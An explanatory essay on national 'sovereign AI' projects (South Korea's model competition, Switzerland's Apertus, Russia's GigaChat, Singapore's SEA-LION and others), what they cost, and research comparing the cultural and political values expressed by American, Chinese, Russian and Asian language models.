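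Building the base model at home does not guarantee local values. A country could pretrain a model on its own text and then, to save money, fine-tune it on answers from an American or Chinese assistant. On the questions those answers cover, the model's defaults could easily be more foreign than those of an American base model that local people had fine-tuned with their own examples.

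## What governments are building under the name of sovereign AI

South Korea's government looks for independence at a different stage. Its science ministry is running a competition to produce a national model. According to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, the ministry wants a domestic model whose developer did everything from the design to the pretraining, so a company that fine-tuned a foreign base model would not qualify, however good its Korean examples were. This rule makes sense as protection against a foreign company withdrawing its model, but much less sense as protection against advice about ageing parents that reflects foreign values. People use the phrase "sovereign AI" for both aims.

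### Five aims with one name

The word "sovereignty" was ambiguous long before AI. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) borrow a list from the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who found that states use the word for four things: controlling what crosses their borders, governing effectively inside them, keeping outside powers out of their decisions, and having other states recognise them. A rule that data must stay in the European Union concerns borders, while France's AI partnership with the United Arab Emirates is partly about international standing.

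In practice, governments pursue five aims. One is control of computing, which means having the chips and data centres at home. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, defines sovereign AI as a nation's ability to produce AI "using its own infrastructure, data, workforce, and business networks", and it sells the infrastructure. A country could control its computing and still run only foreign models.

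Supply security means being able to keep using AI when a foreign company changes its terms. The Asia Business Daily reports that Seoul wanted protection in case American or Chinese companies suddenly raised prices or revoked licences. The risk is greatest for services that run on the seller's computers. Yew and colleagues point out that cloud companies can cut customers off, as Microsoft did to an Israeli military unit in 2025. A country that downloads an open-weight model faces less risk because it can keep its copy, though it has no right to the next version.

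Many governments also want AI that works well in their languages. *Large language models as attributes of statehood* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) reports that Estonia spends close to €1 million a year on language resources, such as dictionaries and collections of text, and Lithuania almost €10 million. In 2022 Spain allocated €1 billion over five years to Spanish and the country's other languages, with the explicit aim of dominating AI services in Latin America, where an assistant from Spain would also be a foreign product.

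Industrial policy is a fourth aim. The Korean project is meant to help make the country one of the top three in AI. Singapore trained a model mainly to have people who knew how to do it, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Some of the model's builders helped write that paper, which is a guide for governments.

Official statements of the fifth aim, values, tend to be brief. Digital Today lists "cultural" dependence on foreign models among the problems the Korean project should solve, along with technological dependence and economic security. The head of Serbia's e-government services called a new national model an instrument of "state sovereignty", a phrase with many possible meanings. The American action plan is more direct, calling for models "founded on American values".

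Lu and colleagues argue that a model citizens consult determines how an issue is framed and what counts as a reasonable conclusion, so a government that relies on a foreign model may lose influence over how subjects such as history and national identity are presented. They write that a government that owns its model can ensure that the model's values "remain consistent with local culture and national norms". They add that some governments may want to use such models to keep up traditions that young people are giving up.

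"Ensure" is too strong, since a home-built model can still pick up foreign values. In the same paper, the Singaporean and Swiss teams' reasons for building their models include expertise, restrictive licences, neglected languages and the rights of data owners, but not national norms.

Politically sensitive answers have been a more concrete motive. According to Yew and colleagues, Korean efforts gained support after OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims, as disputed. The South Korean government holds that there is no dispute. A model that gave this position could still give the eldest child the same advice as ChatGPT.

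### Where the models come from

A government can have a model trained from scratch, pay for further training of a foreign open model, or license a foreign service. The table shows seven projects that took one or both of the first two routes.

| Country and model | Starting point | Main backer | Stated aim on culture or values | First release | How people reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: A.X K2 and two rivals | from scratch | companies, with state-funded chips | less "cultural" dependence | 2026 | company apps and, as planned, a web portal |
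| Switzerland: Apertus | from scratch | public universities and supercomputer | openness, respect for data owners | 2025 | free download |
| Russia: GigaChat | from scratch | Sber, a majority state-owned bank | Russian "cultural specifics" | 2023 | website, Telegram bot |
| United Arab Emirates: Falcon | from scratch | state-backed research institute | local dialects and culture | 2023 | free download |
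| Singapore: SEA-LION | from scratch, later foreign open models | government | mainly regional languages | 2023 | free download |
| Bulgaria: BgGPT | Google's Gemma 2 | state-funded institute | mainly education and data security | 2024 | free download, website |
| India: Sarvam's models | some from scratch, some foreign | investors, with state-funded chips | mainly Indian languages | 2023 | free download, company services |

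Lu and colleagues recount that Swiss researchers already had Alps, a new public supercomputer with about 11,000 Nvidia chips, and wanted to find out whether it could handle training on this scale. They trained Apertus, whose largest version has 70 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of public web text, which they filtered to respect the owners' rights. The values they stress are about how to make a model, although they also wrote a charter for its answers. Respecting copyright does not determine what an assistant says about, for example, children's duty to their parents.

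A model built from scratch in one country may still be trained on large amounts of foreign text, as Russia's GigaChat shows. Its developers, who work for a subsidiary of Sber, write in *GigaChat Family* (2025) that the shortage of Russian base models leaves the "cultural specifics" of the language and country unaddressed, and they pretrained their own. Yet the web text they used was 64% English and only 26% Russian. They had little choice, because far more good text exists in English. The developers did control fine-tuning, since people wrote or checked the example dialogues. But on questions those examples don't cover, the model may have picked up leanings from American and British websites. Many other Russian models are adaptations of China's Qwen or France's Mistral.

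The Arabic version of the Emirati model Falcon had similar training data. Its developers started with an earlier Falcon model and trained it on a further 161 billion tokens of Arabic and 156 billion of English.

Singapore switched from training its own models to adapting foreign ones as better foreign models appeared. AI Singapore pretrained the first SEA-LION models itself, partly because the licence of Meta's first Llama model ruled out commercial use. By the second version, open models with looser licences were available, and the leading developers were training on far more text than a government team could legally collect. So the team took foreign models and continued their pretraining with text in languages such as Khmer, Burmese and Lao. It increased the model's size to 70 billion parameters for the third version, then reduced it to 27 billion for the fourth because users in the region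 said large models cost too much to run. In late 2025 AI Singapore also released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen.

The 70-billion-parameter version of SEA-LION was fine-tuned on 12.3 million pairs of requests and answers in English and 4.5 million in Southeast Asian languages, so almost three quarters of the examples were in English. The English examples may do no harm if they are about mathematics or programming, but those about families could easily outweigh the local ones. To gather some material that no website had, the team sent people to interview farmers and migrant workers and to record subjects on which social norms matter.

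The Bulgarian research institute INSAIT built BgGPT by further training an existing model. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) reports that in December 2024 BgGPT did better than ChatGPT and Llama on some Bulgarian school exams. The paper puts the government's investment in the model at $100 million, but that sum probably covers the whole institute, since adapting a model costs far less. School exams test knowledge and language, so the result doesn't show that BgGPT's advice better reflects Bulgarian values.

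In India, the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam has adapted models from Meta and Mistral and trained others from scratch, the largest of which came out in February 2026. BharatGen, a publicly funded project, is meant to help with farming and education, among other things. In Latin America, developers led by Chile's national AI centre built Latam-GPT from Meta's Llama.

Other governments buy AI services. Estonia arranged a school version of ChatGPT in early 2025, and later that year El Salvador agreed with xAI to use Grok in an educational programme for public schools. These deals give children assistants with a foreign company's defaults, while most national models have not yet reached children with local ones. Vietnam has its own platforms and cloud but also partners with Nvidia, Japan's NTT Data and China's Huawei. Lu and colleagues suspect that governments buy more than the public record shows,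 because such contracts are often confidential.

### South Korea's competition

South Korea has gone furthest in defining what counts as independent. It launched its competition in June 2025, chose five teams, and set a target of at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). In January 2026 the ministry eliminated two teams. NC AI, the games company's subsidiary, scored too low. Naver Cloud, part of the country's main search company, scored well enough but had used Qwen's encoder, a component that turns images and sound into numbers a language model can process.

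The ministry allowed teams to use open-source designs but required them to start with fresh weights and train them on their own data. The Asia Business Daily reports that Naver had used the encoder's weights without modification. Naver replied that it had its own encoder and that further training had enabled the model to recognise the Korean cultural context.

Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, thinks the ministry chose the wrong test and that a model is sovereign if its owner has the right and ability to change and run it, wherever the weights came from. Others pointed out that a team is more likely to reach the 95% target if it can borrow good components. Seong-yeop Lee, of Korea University, defended the decision because the models are meant for critical national infrastructure, but also wanted more precise criteria.

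The rule is a poor test of values. It covers a borrowed image encoder, which should have little influence on advice about marriage or parents, but not training on a foreign assistant's answers, which a team can do without using any of that assistant's weights.

The second round, in August 2026, had four teams because the ministry had added the start-up Motif Technologies. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert ratings for 35 and user ratings for 25. *Science Ministry Publishes Detailed Scores for National AI Model Project* (Choi, Ahn and Seo, 2026) gives the results.

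| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif had the best benchmark results but was eliminated because people liked its model least. None of the three scoring categories was about values, although the raters may have considered values when scoring. Ordinary citizens controlled only 10 of the 100 points. The ministry chose 200 citizens at random from about 1,400 volunteers, and 185 completed the task. Their scores did not change who advanced.

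For the second half of 2026, the government is lending each remaining team about 1,000 chips. Renting them for six months would cost about 40 billion won per team, according to Ahn's *120 Billion Won of GPU Support for Three National AI Teams* (2026). Running nonstop, the chips would give each team about 4.4 million chip-hours of computing. The Swiss used about 6 million, on older chips, for a model that was not intended to match the world's best.

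The government seems to have reached a similar conclusion. At the end of September, Korean media reported that the ministry was reconsidering the whole project. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replied that the project would continue and argued that industry needs models chosen for "cost, speed, security and specialization", a list that does not include culture.

In early October the vice minister, Ryu Je-myeong, announced a separate programme for more powerful models. Ahn's *Vice Minister: National Model Project Will Continue, with New Push for Frontier AI* (2026) puts the state's planned investment at 4.7 trillion won, roughly $3 billion, with private investors expected to match it. Ryu said that competing with the richest American companies on equal terms was unrealistic, and that the aim was to roughly match China's best models. The older competition will choose its two winners in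 February 2027, according to Lee's *National Model Project Will Run to the End* (2026).

### Who uses the national models

Most South Koreans who use an AI assistant use an American one, according to figures from a company that tracks phone apps (Choi, 2026, *18 Million Koreans Use ChatGPT*).

| App | Monthly users in South Korea, October 2026 | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 18.76 million | up 44% |
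| Claude | about 2.1 million | about 15 times as many |
| A-dot (SK Telecom) | about 1.07 million | down 42.5% |

ChatGPT's users also spent an average of 163 minutes a month with it, up from 110 minutes a year earlier. The figures leave out use through web browsers and understate use of Google's Gemini, which people can open from inside another app. They may also miss Koreans who use a domestic model inside another service. But SK Telecom has offered foreign models through A-dot, so not everyone who opens that app is using a Korean model.

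A company with millions of phone customers and the best-scoring team in a national competition lost two fifths of its app's users in a year. Koreans may want the more capable assistant without preferring American values, just as French viewers who disliked American influence still watched American films. In July the government promised a free chatbot based on domestic technology by the end of 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *South Korea Promises Free Homegrown AI Chatbot This Year* (2026). Upstage plans to put its model into the web portal Daum, which might work better because people would not have to choose a new app.

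User numbers are harder to find for models that people download. Lu and colleagues describe the training of SEA-LION and Apertus in detail but don't report how many people use them. They stress that neither Singapore nor Switzerland requires anyone to use these models, and that both countries use commercial models for much of their ordinary work. They also cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have 88% of the market for models that businesses build into their own software. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, but even a much lower figure would leave little room for national models.

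Many of the public projects that Bondarenko and colleagues collected are meant for office work. A Serbian model analyses legal documents, a Swedish one has summarised medical records, and an assistant in North Macedonia answers questions about state aid. An eldest child who wants advice about a job abroad is unlikely to consult any of these. An exception is UlizaLlama, from the Kenyan organisation Jacaranda Health, which drafts medical advice for pregnant women and new mothers that human reviewers check and edit before it goes out. It is adapted from an American model, yet Kenyan mothers may get more local advice from it than from a model trained entirely in Kenya with nobody checking the answers.

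### Building or buying

The cost of building a model depends mostly on whether a country does its own pretraining. Lu and colleagues give computing times for eight models, though some cover only one stage of training. Where they also give a total cost, as for China's DeepSeek V3 and the American Olmo 3.1, the price is about $2 per chip-hour. At that price, Apertus's 6 million chip-hours of training would cost about $12 million. The 70-billion-weight SEA-LION, which started from Llama, took about 76,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $150,000.

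These sums cover only the final training run. The research group Epoch AI estimates that all the computing for a model's development, including failed attempts, costs 1.2 to 4 times as much. By that estimate, the computing for Apertus would have cost between $14 million and $48 million, excluding salaries. Lu and colleagues suggest that governments look at the market value of companies that have built comparable models, which is often in the billions. Market value is a poor guide to the price of one model, since investors are also paying for future products, but it gives some idea of the cost of keeping a team together.

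Skilled people may be scarcer than chips. Training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, more than half of them because of faults in the chips or their memory, so the training software has to recover from failures. Lu and colleagues consider software for training at that scale one of the costs that newcomers most often underestimate. They also argue that waiting makes it harder for a country to catch up, because teams learn by doing, and they recommend small pilot projects for governments that are not ready for a large one.

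The cost of local data can vary widely depending on whom a developer pays. According to Yew and colleagues, the American data company Scale AI paid $21.55 an hour for work in German and $1.43 for work in Telugu, which has more than 80 million speakers in India. A ministry could afford many Telugu answers at that rate, but it might reasonably hesitate to underpay the people whose culture it wants to preserve.

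The case for buying is that the product already exists, works well and needs few local experts. Companies also replace their models with better ones within about a year, so a government that builds its own has to keep up or lose users. Building can also go badly wrong, as it did in New York City, which spent more than $600,000 on a chatbot for legal questions and shut it down because its advice was unreliable. The case for building is strongest for languages that companies neglect, for secret work, and for services that must keep running in a crisis or a trade dispute.

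A government's influence over a model's default values depends on which parts of the model its contract lets it control. If it pays for each request to a company's servers, the company can change the defaults at any time, and the government may not notice. A private copy of a commercial model stays the same until the buyer replaces it. Some agencies connect a purchased model to their own files, as SkillsFuture Singapore, a training agency, does to analyse 30,000 customer cases a quarter. This supplies local facts but doesn't change the model's defaults. If a government trains an open model further, it controls the example answers used in that training, which are the part it most needs to control.

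A government that mainly wants a model with different values should therefore expect computing costs closer to SEA-LION's than to Apertus's. Lu and colleagues also advise countries short of money or experts to concentrate on the later stages of training, though for other reasons. The larger sums that Seoul is now preparing to spend make sense for capability and security but, judging by the evidence about training, would add much less to its control over values.

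### Sovereignty for sale

Companies sell sovereign AI as a product, and some critics think this defeats the purpose. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, tells governments that "every country needs sovereign AI". He says it captures "your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". Nvidia works with more than ten countries on such projects. Amazon and Microsoft offer sovereign clouds for Europe, and OpenAI has promoted its data centre project in Norway in similar terms.

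Yew and colleagues compare this trade with that of American and British oil companies in the Middle East before governments there nationalised the industry. Aramco, then an American company, called its business in Saudi Arabia a partnership and hired historians and political scientists to present it as part of nation-building. This suited the king, who used the company's technology to extend his authority. Nvidia also speaks of partnership and national leadership, and its announcements let governments show they are acting on AI, so both sides gain from the word "sovereign" whether or not the country ends up with more control.

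In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company answered disputes over profits and labour with elaborate royalty formulas, which shifted the argument from British control of the oil to the size of Iran's payment. Yew and colleagues see a parallel in cloud companies that offer encryption and storage inside Europe as "sovereignty controls". A customer can then choose where its data is stored, but American law may still oblige an American company to hand it over. France's digital minister has called such offers "sovereignty-washing".

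Oil producers still depended on foreign experts after nationalisation, because the companies had mostly taught local workers to operate particular machines and kept research and engineering abroad. A country that learns AI on Nvidia's tools may become dependent in a similar way. The company's model-building software is open source, but using it in a finished service requires a licence that costs at least $4,500 per chip per year. Yew and colleagues therefore want governments to measure how much skill they gain from deals with suppliers like Nvidia. The oil company Aramco, now Saudi-owned, scores its suppliers on the local staff they train, the research they do in the kingdom and the salaries they pay to Saudis.

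Yew and colleagues admit that the comparison is imperfect. Oil companies came for a resource the host country already had, whereas AI companies claim to bring the resource with them. A difference that matters more for values is that an open model, unlike oil, is not used up. Anyone can copy it indefinitely, and its maker cannot take the copies back.

The criticism is therefore more convincing about computing and supply than about values. The Swiss trained Apertus on Nvidia's chips, but the chips did not affect how it would answer a question about parents. A chip company can influence such answers when it also provides the model. Nvidia says it has trained more than 100,000 developers in India, and some Indian companies build their services on its Hindi model, Nemotron-4-Mini-Hindi-4B. An eldest child in Delhi could use such a service, in Hindi, on a computer in Mumbai, and still receive advice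 based on defaults that came from California.

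## Whether models from different countries express different values

A person in Delhi who consults a Californian model loses something only if an Indian model would have answered differently. Governments that pay for national models tend to assume that those models would give different answers. Researchers have tested this assumption in several ways, mostly on American and Chinese models, and their results seem to contradict each other. One study finds that Chinese models give American answers, another finds that they give Chinese answers, and a third finds that American models give answers at odds with American views.

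### Personal morality

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two questionnaires to ten American and ten Chinese models, including versions of GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen. In the first, respondents rate how well each of 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity describes them. The second has 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can ever be justified. The researchers averaged each model's answers over 20 runs and compared them with the answers of individual people, using cosine similarity on centred ratings. About 500 people from each country answered the first questionnaire, and 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 Americans answered the second.

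All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese respondents. On the survey questions, a model's similarity to a Chinese respondent was on average 0.30 lower than its similarity to an American one. A model's origin changed this gap by only 0.03 (about 0.285 for Chinese models and 0.315 for American ones). On the moral questionnaire, origin made no detectable difference. The language of the questions and an instruction to answer as a Chinese or American person each had about five times the effect of the model's origin, but most of the gap remained.

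A few subjects account for much of the gap. Americans and the models rated statements about care highest, while Chinese respondents gave them only average ratings. Chinese respondents also rated homosexuality and casual sex as less justifiable, and corporal punishment and wrongly claiming benefits as more justifiable. Leaving out the question on homosexuality reduced the gap by about a tenth, the most of any question. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did, which is surprising given the Chinese government's rule that models must embody socialist values.

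The moral questionnaire produced the weaker of the two results. The average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, so almost any set of answers might look closer to the Americans on this test. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that every model leaned towards the Americans more strongly than the Chinese average did. The survey questions did not have this problem, but five models refused to answer some of them, such as the one on abortion, so that result is based on fifteen models.

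The 19 survey questions also leave out the subjects on which Chinese rules are likely to matter most. The survey has no Chinese answers to some of its questions on security and political regimes, so the researchers used a section mostly about private conduct. A model that gives permissive answers about divorce could easily still restrict what it says about the Communist Party.

Haslett and colleagues compared only China and the United States, so a model that answered like a typical Finn, as GPT-4o did in the study by Tao and colleagues, would probably count as American. Their study therefore gives good evidence that Chinese models do not share typical Chinese views on private morality, but weaker evidence that the views these models express are specifically American.

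An earlier comparison, which Haslett and colleagues review, found that two American models expressed individualist values and two Chinese models, ChatGLM-2 and Ernie, expressed collectivist ones, as many people would expect. But its only human respondents were 30 Chinese university students, used as a stand-in for Westerners. Chinese and American models may also have become more alike since then.

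### Political debates

Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* that models reflect the countries that produced them. They collected 281 statements, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", from the debating website Kialo. They scored what agreement with each statement implies on the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture, which include individualism and acceptance of unequal power. They had GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 judge the statements in English, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 judge them in Chinese.

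The American models' answers generally favored banning unpaid internships and letting everyone decide when and how to die. The Chinese models' answers opposed both. The two pairs of models differed on all six dimensions in roughly the same way as Hofstede's scores for the two countries.

However, this comparison used only the statements on which the two pairs had answered differently. One pair's score on such a statement is usually the reverse of the other's, so the method would place the pairs well apart even if they disagreed on very few statements. The direction of the differences is better evidence, since all six would go in the expected direction by chance only once in 64 attempts if the dimensions were independent. But they are not independent, because many statements count towards more than one dimension.

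When Negru and colleagues included all the relevant statements, the national pattern mostly disappeared. The table shows each model's average in its developer's language, on a scale from -2 to 2.

| Dimension | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of unequal power | -0.10 | -0.52 | -0.43 | -0.04 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Achievement over quality of life | -0.33 | -0.58 | -0.55 | 0.00 |
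| Avoidance of uncertainty | -0.67 | 0.07 | -0.11 | -0.48 |
| Long-term outlook | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Indulgence | -0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | -0.70 |

DeepSeek is closer to Llama than to Qwen on five of the six dimensions, and GPT is closer to Qwen than to Llama on four. Based on these numbers alone, one would probably pair GPT with Qwen and Llama with DeepSeek. Negru and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek and Qwen may capture different but equally valid sides of Chinese culture, or that DeepSeek's makers had international users in mind. The first explanation would be hard to disprove, since almost any score could represent some side of a country as large as China.

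The study has other weaknesses. It used the same four model families to classify which dimensions each statement measured, although people checked a sample of 56 statements and mostly agreed with the classifications. Google Translate produced the Chinese versions, and no Chinese speaker checked them.

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl and colleagues found that a model's origin affects the values it expresses. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models from United Nations Voting Data*, cites the paper among several studies in which models' judgements of countries and historical events varied with the model's origin, the language of the prompt and the later stages of training. Two companies in California can have different ideologies, though, so a finding that models reflect their creators' ideology does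 not imply that American models resemble each other.

### Votes at the United Nations

Chupilkin tested how GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek would each vote on 5,555 resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted without unanimous support between 1946 and 2025. The prompt instructed the models to judge only the content, assume that they represented no country, and answer with one word: support, abstain or oppose.

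A simple way to compare a model with a country is to score each resolution and take the average. Identical votes score 1, an abstention set against a vote for or against scores 0.75, and opposite votes score 0. This makes any model that supports nearly everything look like any country that does the same. Chupilkin therefore relied mainly on a method that political scientists use to place countries on a line according to their votes:

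$$Z_{iv}=\beta_v\theta_i+\varepsilon_{iv}$$

Here *θ* is the position of voter *i* on the line, *β* measures how sharply resolution *v* divides voters along it, *ε* is random variation, and *Z* is the voter's inclination to support the resolution. Each resolution has two cut-offs for *Z*. A voter votes in favour above the upper cut-off, votes against below the lower one, and abstains in between. If *β* is close to zero, the vote depends little on the voter's position, so the method gives it little weight. Positions on the line have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with the United States towards the positive end. Chupilkin let positions shift from year to year, and the table gives averages for 2001 to 2025.

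| Model | Resolutions supported | Position on the line | Closest permanent member of the Security Council | Distance from the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | -0.17 | Russia | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.5% | -0.03 | Russia | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8% | 0.24 | Russia | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek | 37.8% | 0.79 | France | 1.5 |

Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, the United States was furthest from every model, including the three American ones. On the simple score, DeepSeek agreed most with France and least with China, while the American models agreed most with China.

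These rankings are less dramatic than they sound. The three American models are all within a quarter of a standard deviation of the average for the world's governments, whereas the United States is about 2.2 standard deviations from it, which makes it the outlier. In 2020, for example, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against a resolution on the right to food. All four models supported the resolution, but so did 187 countries, so their support doesn't imply sympathy with Russia.

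DeepSeek's position near France may also have little to do with sympathy for the West, since the model opposed a large number of resolutions overall. The United States opposed 2,104 resolutions that both China and Russia supported. DeepSeek supported 36% of these and, by subtraction, about 39% of the others, so American opposition seems to have had little influence on its choices. Claude supported 65% of the 2,104 and about 86% of the rest, a much larger difference, although it usually abstained on the resolutions it did not support.

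The models may also have judged something different from what governments vote on. A 2024 resolution against an arms race in outer space had an aim that most people share, but it also welcomed a draft treaty from China and Russia. A government votes on the whole text with its allies and rivals in mind, while a model that has to judge the content in one word may respond mostly to the aim. All the resolutions had passed, so the test cannot distinguish support for UN principles from a general tendency to agree. Chupilkin used one English prompt and collected one answer per resolution, and different wording might have changed the results, particularly DeepSeek's.

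### What "American values" can mean

Both the White House and its critics abroad talk about AI models with American values. "American values" can mean what most Americans think or what their government does, and the two can conflict. American models express views on divorce and casual sex that are closer to the American public's than to the Chinese public's, but they support resolutions on poverty and Palestinian self-determination that American diplomats vote against. These findings are compatible, since most Americans have presumably never thought about the resolutions.

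Americans also disagree about abortion, casual sex and smacking children. Haslett and colleagues point out that the models' answers on homosexuality and corporal punishment fit a liberal outlook. A conservative in Texas might therefore find a model's default answers nearly as foreign as a conservative in Chengdu would.

The complaint about exported values is mostly about private life. If an assistant encouraged an eldest child in Delhi to leave, its agreement with most countries about outer space would do little to reassure the parents. The UN votes matter more to a foreign ministry that uses a model to draft policy. Chupilkin's results suggest that such a ministry should not expect a domestic company's model to share its government's positions.

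### Russian and Asian models

Didenko and colleagues included eight Russian models in GYROval, their scenario test. A model's score is the share of the English scenarios in which it chose the second option, usually the more secular or emancipative one. The table shows each model's average score across the four roles.

| Developer's country | Models | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
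| Russia | 8 | 66% | 58% and 73% |
| United States | 9 | 66% | 55% and 84% |
| China | 2 | 65% | 64% and 66% |
| France | 1 | 78% | – |

The Russian and American models have the same average score. The highest and lowest scorers of all twenty models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonar Pro, are both American, so every Russian model falls within the American range. T-Pro, a Russian model, scored higher than six of the nine American ones.

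Larger differences appear on some topics, but they go in both directions. In scenarios about family, the American models averaged 79% and six of the Russian models 71%, which is what someone worried about Western values would predict. In scenarios about education, the same Russian models averaged 65% and the American ones 59%. Each topic had only 32 scenarios, and on education the American models ranged from 40% to 85%, so neither difference is strong evidence about the two countries.

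Averages can also hide opposing answers. In an earlier study by the same team, YandexGPT and Sber's GigaChat chose individualist options in some scenarios and collectivist ones in others, with few results in between. The researchers note that some accounts of Russian society describe two cultures coexisting in a similar way. Didenko and colleagues did not test the GYROval scenarios on Russian people, so their results don't show whether Russian models are closer to Russian opinion than American models are.

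For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), Yao, Hwang and colleagues recruited more than 700 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in two values questionnaires and then worked through concrete dilemmas, ranking the values that mattered in each and writing down what should be done. In all, they completed about 6,400 of these exercises.

The researchers compared the participants with leading American and Chinese models and with five models from the region: LLM-jp and Swallow from Japan, LG's EXAONE and SK Telecom's A.X from South Korea, and SEA-LION from Singapore. For one of the questionnaires, they measured the distance between a model and a country by averaging the differences in their emphasis on ten basic values, such as security and self-direction.

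By default, the models' answers matched the participants' poorly. Telling the models to answer as members of the culture improved the match on the questionnaires, for both regional and leading models. Even so, random samples of the participants, some containing only a fifth of them, were considerably closer to the full group than either kind of model was.

This result is disappointing for regional models, but it is only a limited test of independent ones, because the SEA-LION version was adapted from China's Qwen and Swallow from an open OpenAI model. SEA-LION is also meant for all of Southeast Asia, whereas the participants from that region were all Singaporean.

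The study also found that, on the same ten values, the average distance between demographic groups within a country was 0.31, nearly as large as the 0.35 between countries. Models that played a national role usually resembled people under 45 more than older people. A Korean model could therefore match the Korean average quite well and still misjudge the views of older Koreans.

### Knowing a place and sharing its values

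A model's origin matters more for what it knows than for the values it expresses. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested 79 models on multiple-choice questions in 13 languages. Some questions were about local culture, such as a country's customs or history, and others needed no local knowledge. Each model answered both kinds in the local language and in English.

Raw scores would mix up two things, how well a model handles a language and how much local knowledge it can reach through it. Zhang and colleagues separated them with a standard formula from educational testing, in which *θ* is a model's ability on one kind of question in one language and *b* is the difficulty of a question:

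$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

They then took the difference in ability between the local language and English on cultural questions, and subtracted the same difference on general questions. The result measures the local language's advantage for reaching local knowledge. The six Chinese models' ability was 1.07 points higher in Chinese than in English on questions about China, but 0.37 lower on general questions, which gives Chinese an advantage of 1.44. For models from elsewhere, ability in Chinese was 0.28 higher on questions about China and 0.46 lower on general questions, an advantage of 0.74.

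The Chinese models' advantage was therefore larger by 0.70, enough to double the odds of a correct answer, for example from 50% to 67%. Models from the United Arab Emirates had a similar advantage in Arabic (1.25 against 0.65), and French models had a smaller one in French (1.05 against 0.75), but there were only two Emirati and three French models. The measure reflects how much a model gains from the local language more than how much it knows overall, so an American model could gain less from Chinese and still answer more questions about China correctly.

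Adapting a foreign model to a language did not always bring this benefit. All five adapted models that the researchers examined improved in their target language relative to English, but only the Greek and Polish ones had a larger advantage in local knowledge than general models did. The advantage was slightly smaller for the Persian and Arabic ones.

Two Chinese model families, Qwen and GLM, appear both in this study and in the one by Haslett and colleagues. Chinese models thus show a clear home advantage in knowledge but hardly any sign of Chinese private morality, though this comparison is only suggestive because no study has given both tests to the same versions of the models. One possible explanation is that models learn facts about China from Chinese text and retain them through later training, while developers everywhere use similar examples to teach models how to respond. A Chinese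 model might know which festivals an eldest child is expected to come home for and still advise the child to take a job abroad.

Some tests measure something between knowledge and values. The cultural sensitivity part of *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a model notices a local taboo that the user has not asked about. Native speakers helped select the scenarios, 100 for each of ten countries. In one Turkish scenario, the user wants help with a larger task and mentions in passing a plan to throw away bread, which many people in Turkey consider disrespectful. Other scenarios concern gifts, funerals, forms of address or laws that a visitor might break.

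The score is the percentage of relevant replies that mention the taboo. Choi and colleagues leave out irrelevant replies so that a model does not lose points on culture for failing to understand the language.

A model that does well on this test would be more useful in Turkey than one that only answers a quiz question about bread correctly, because it applies what it knows without being reminded. But it might not treat the taboo as important in itself. It could warn a user that a decision to move abroad will offend relatives, then explain how to break the news gently. The user's parents might prefer an assistant that asked whether the user should go.

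### Why the results differ

The studies disagree mostly because they asked about different things. A model's country of origin made almost no difference to its answers on private morality but a considerable difference to its local knowledge. The evidence on political topics is mixed, and the models' positions on UN resolutions did not match those of their makers' governments. A single score for how "Chinese" or "American" a model is would average these results together and probably mislead anyone who used it.

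People are not consistent across such tests either. Yao and colleagues used each participant's questionnaire to predict which of two values that person would put first in a dilemma, and were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction in dilemmas about law and rights, but gave self-direction about three times as much weight in dilemmas about their own lives. A model could therefore match a country's questionnaire answers and still give advice that few people there would give. Telling a model to answer as a local brought it closer to participants on the questionnaires, but did not reliably do so on the dilemmas.

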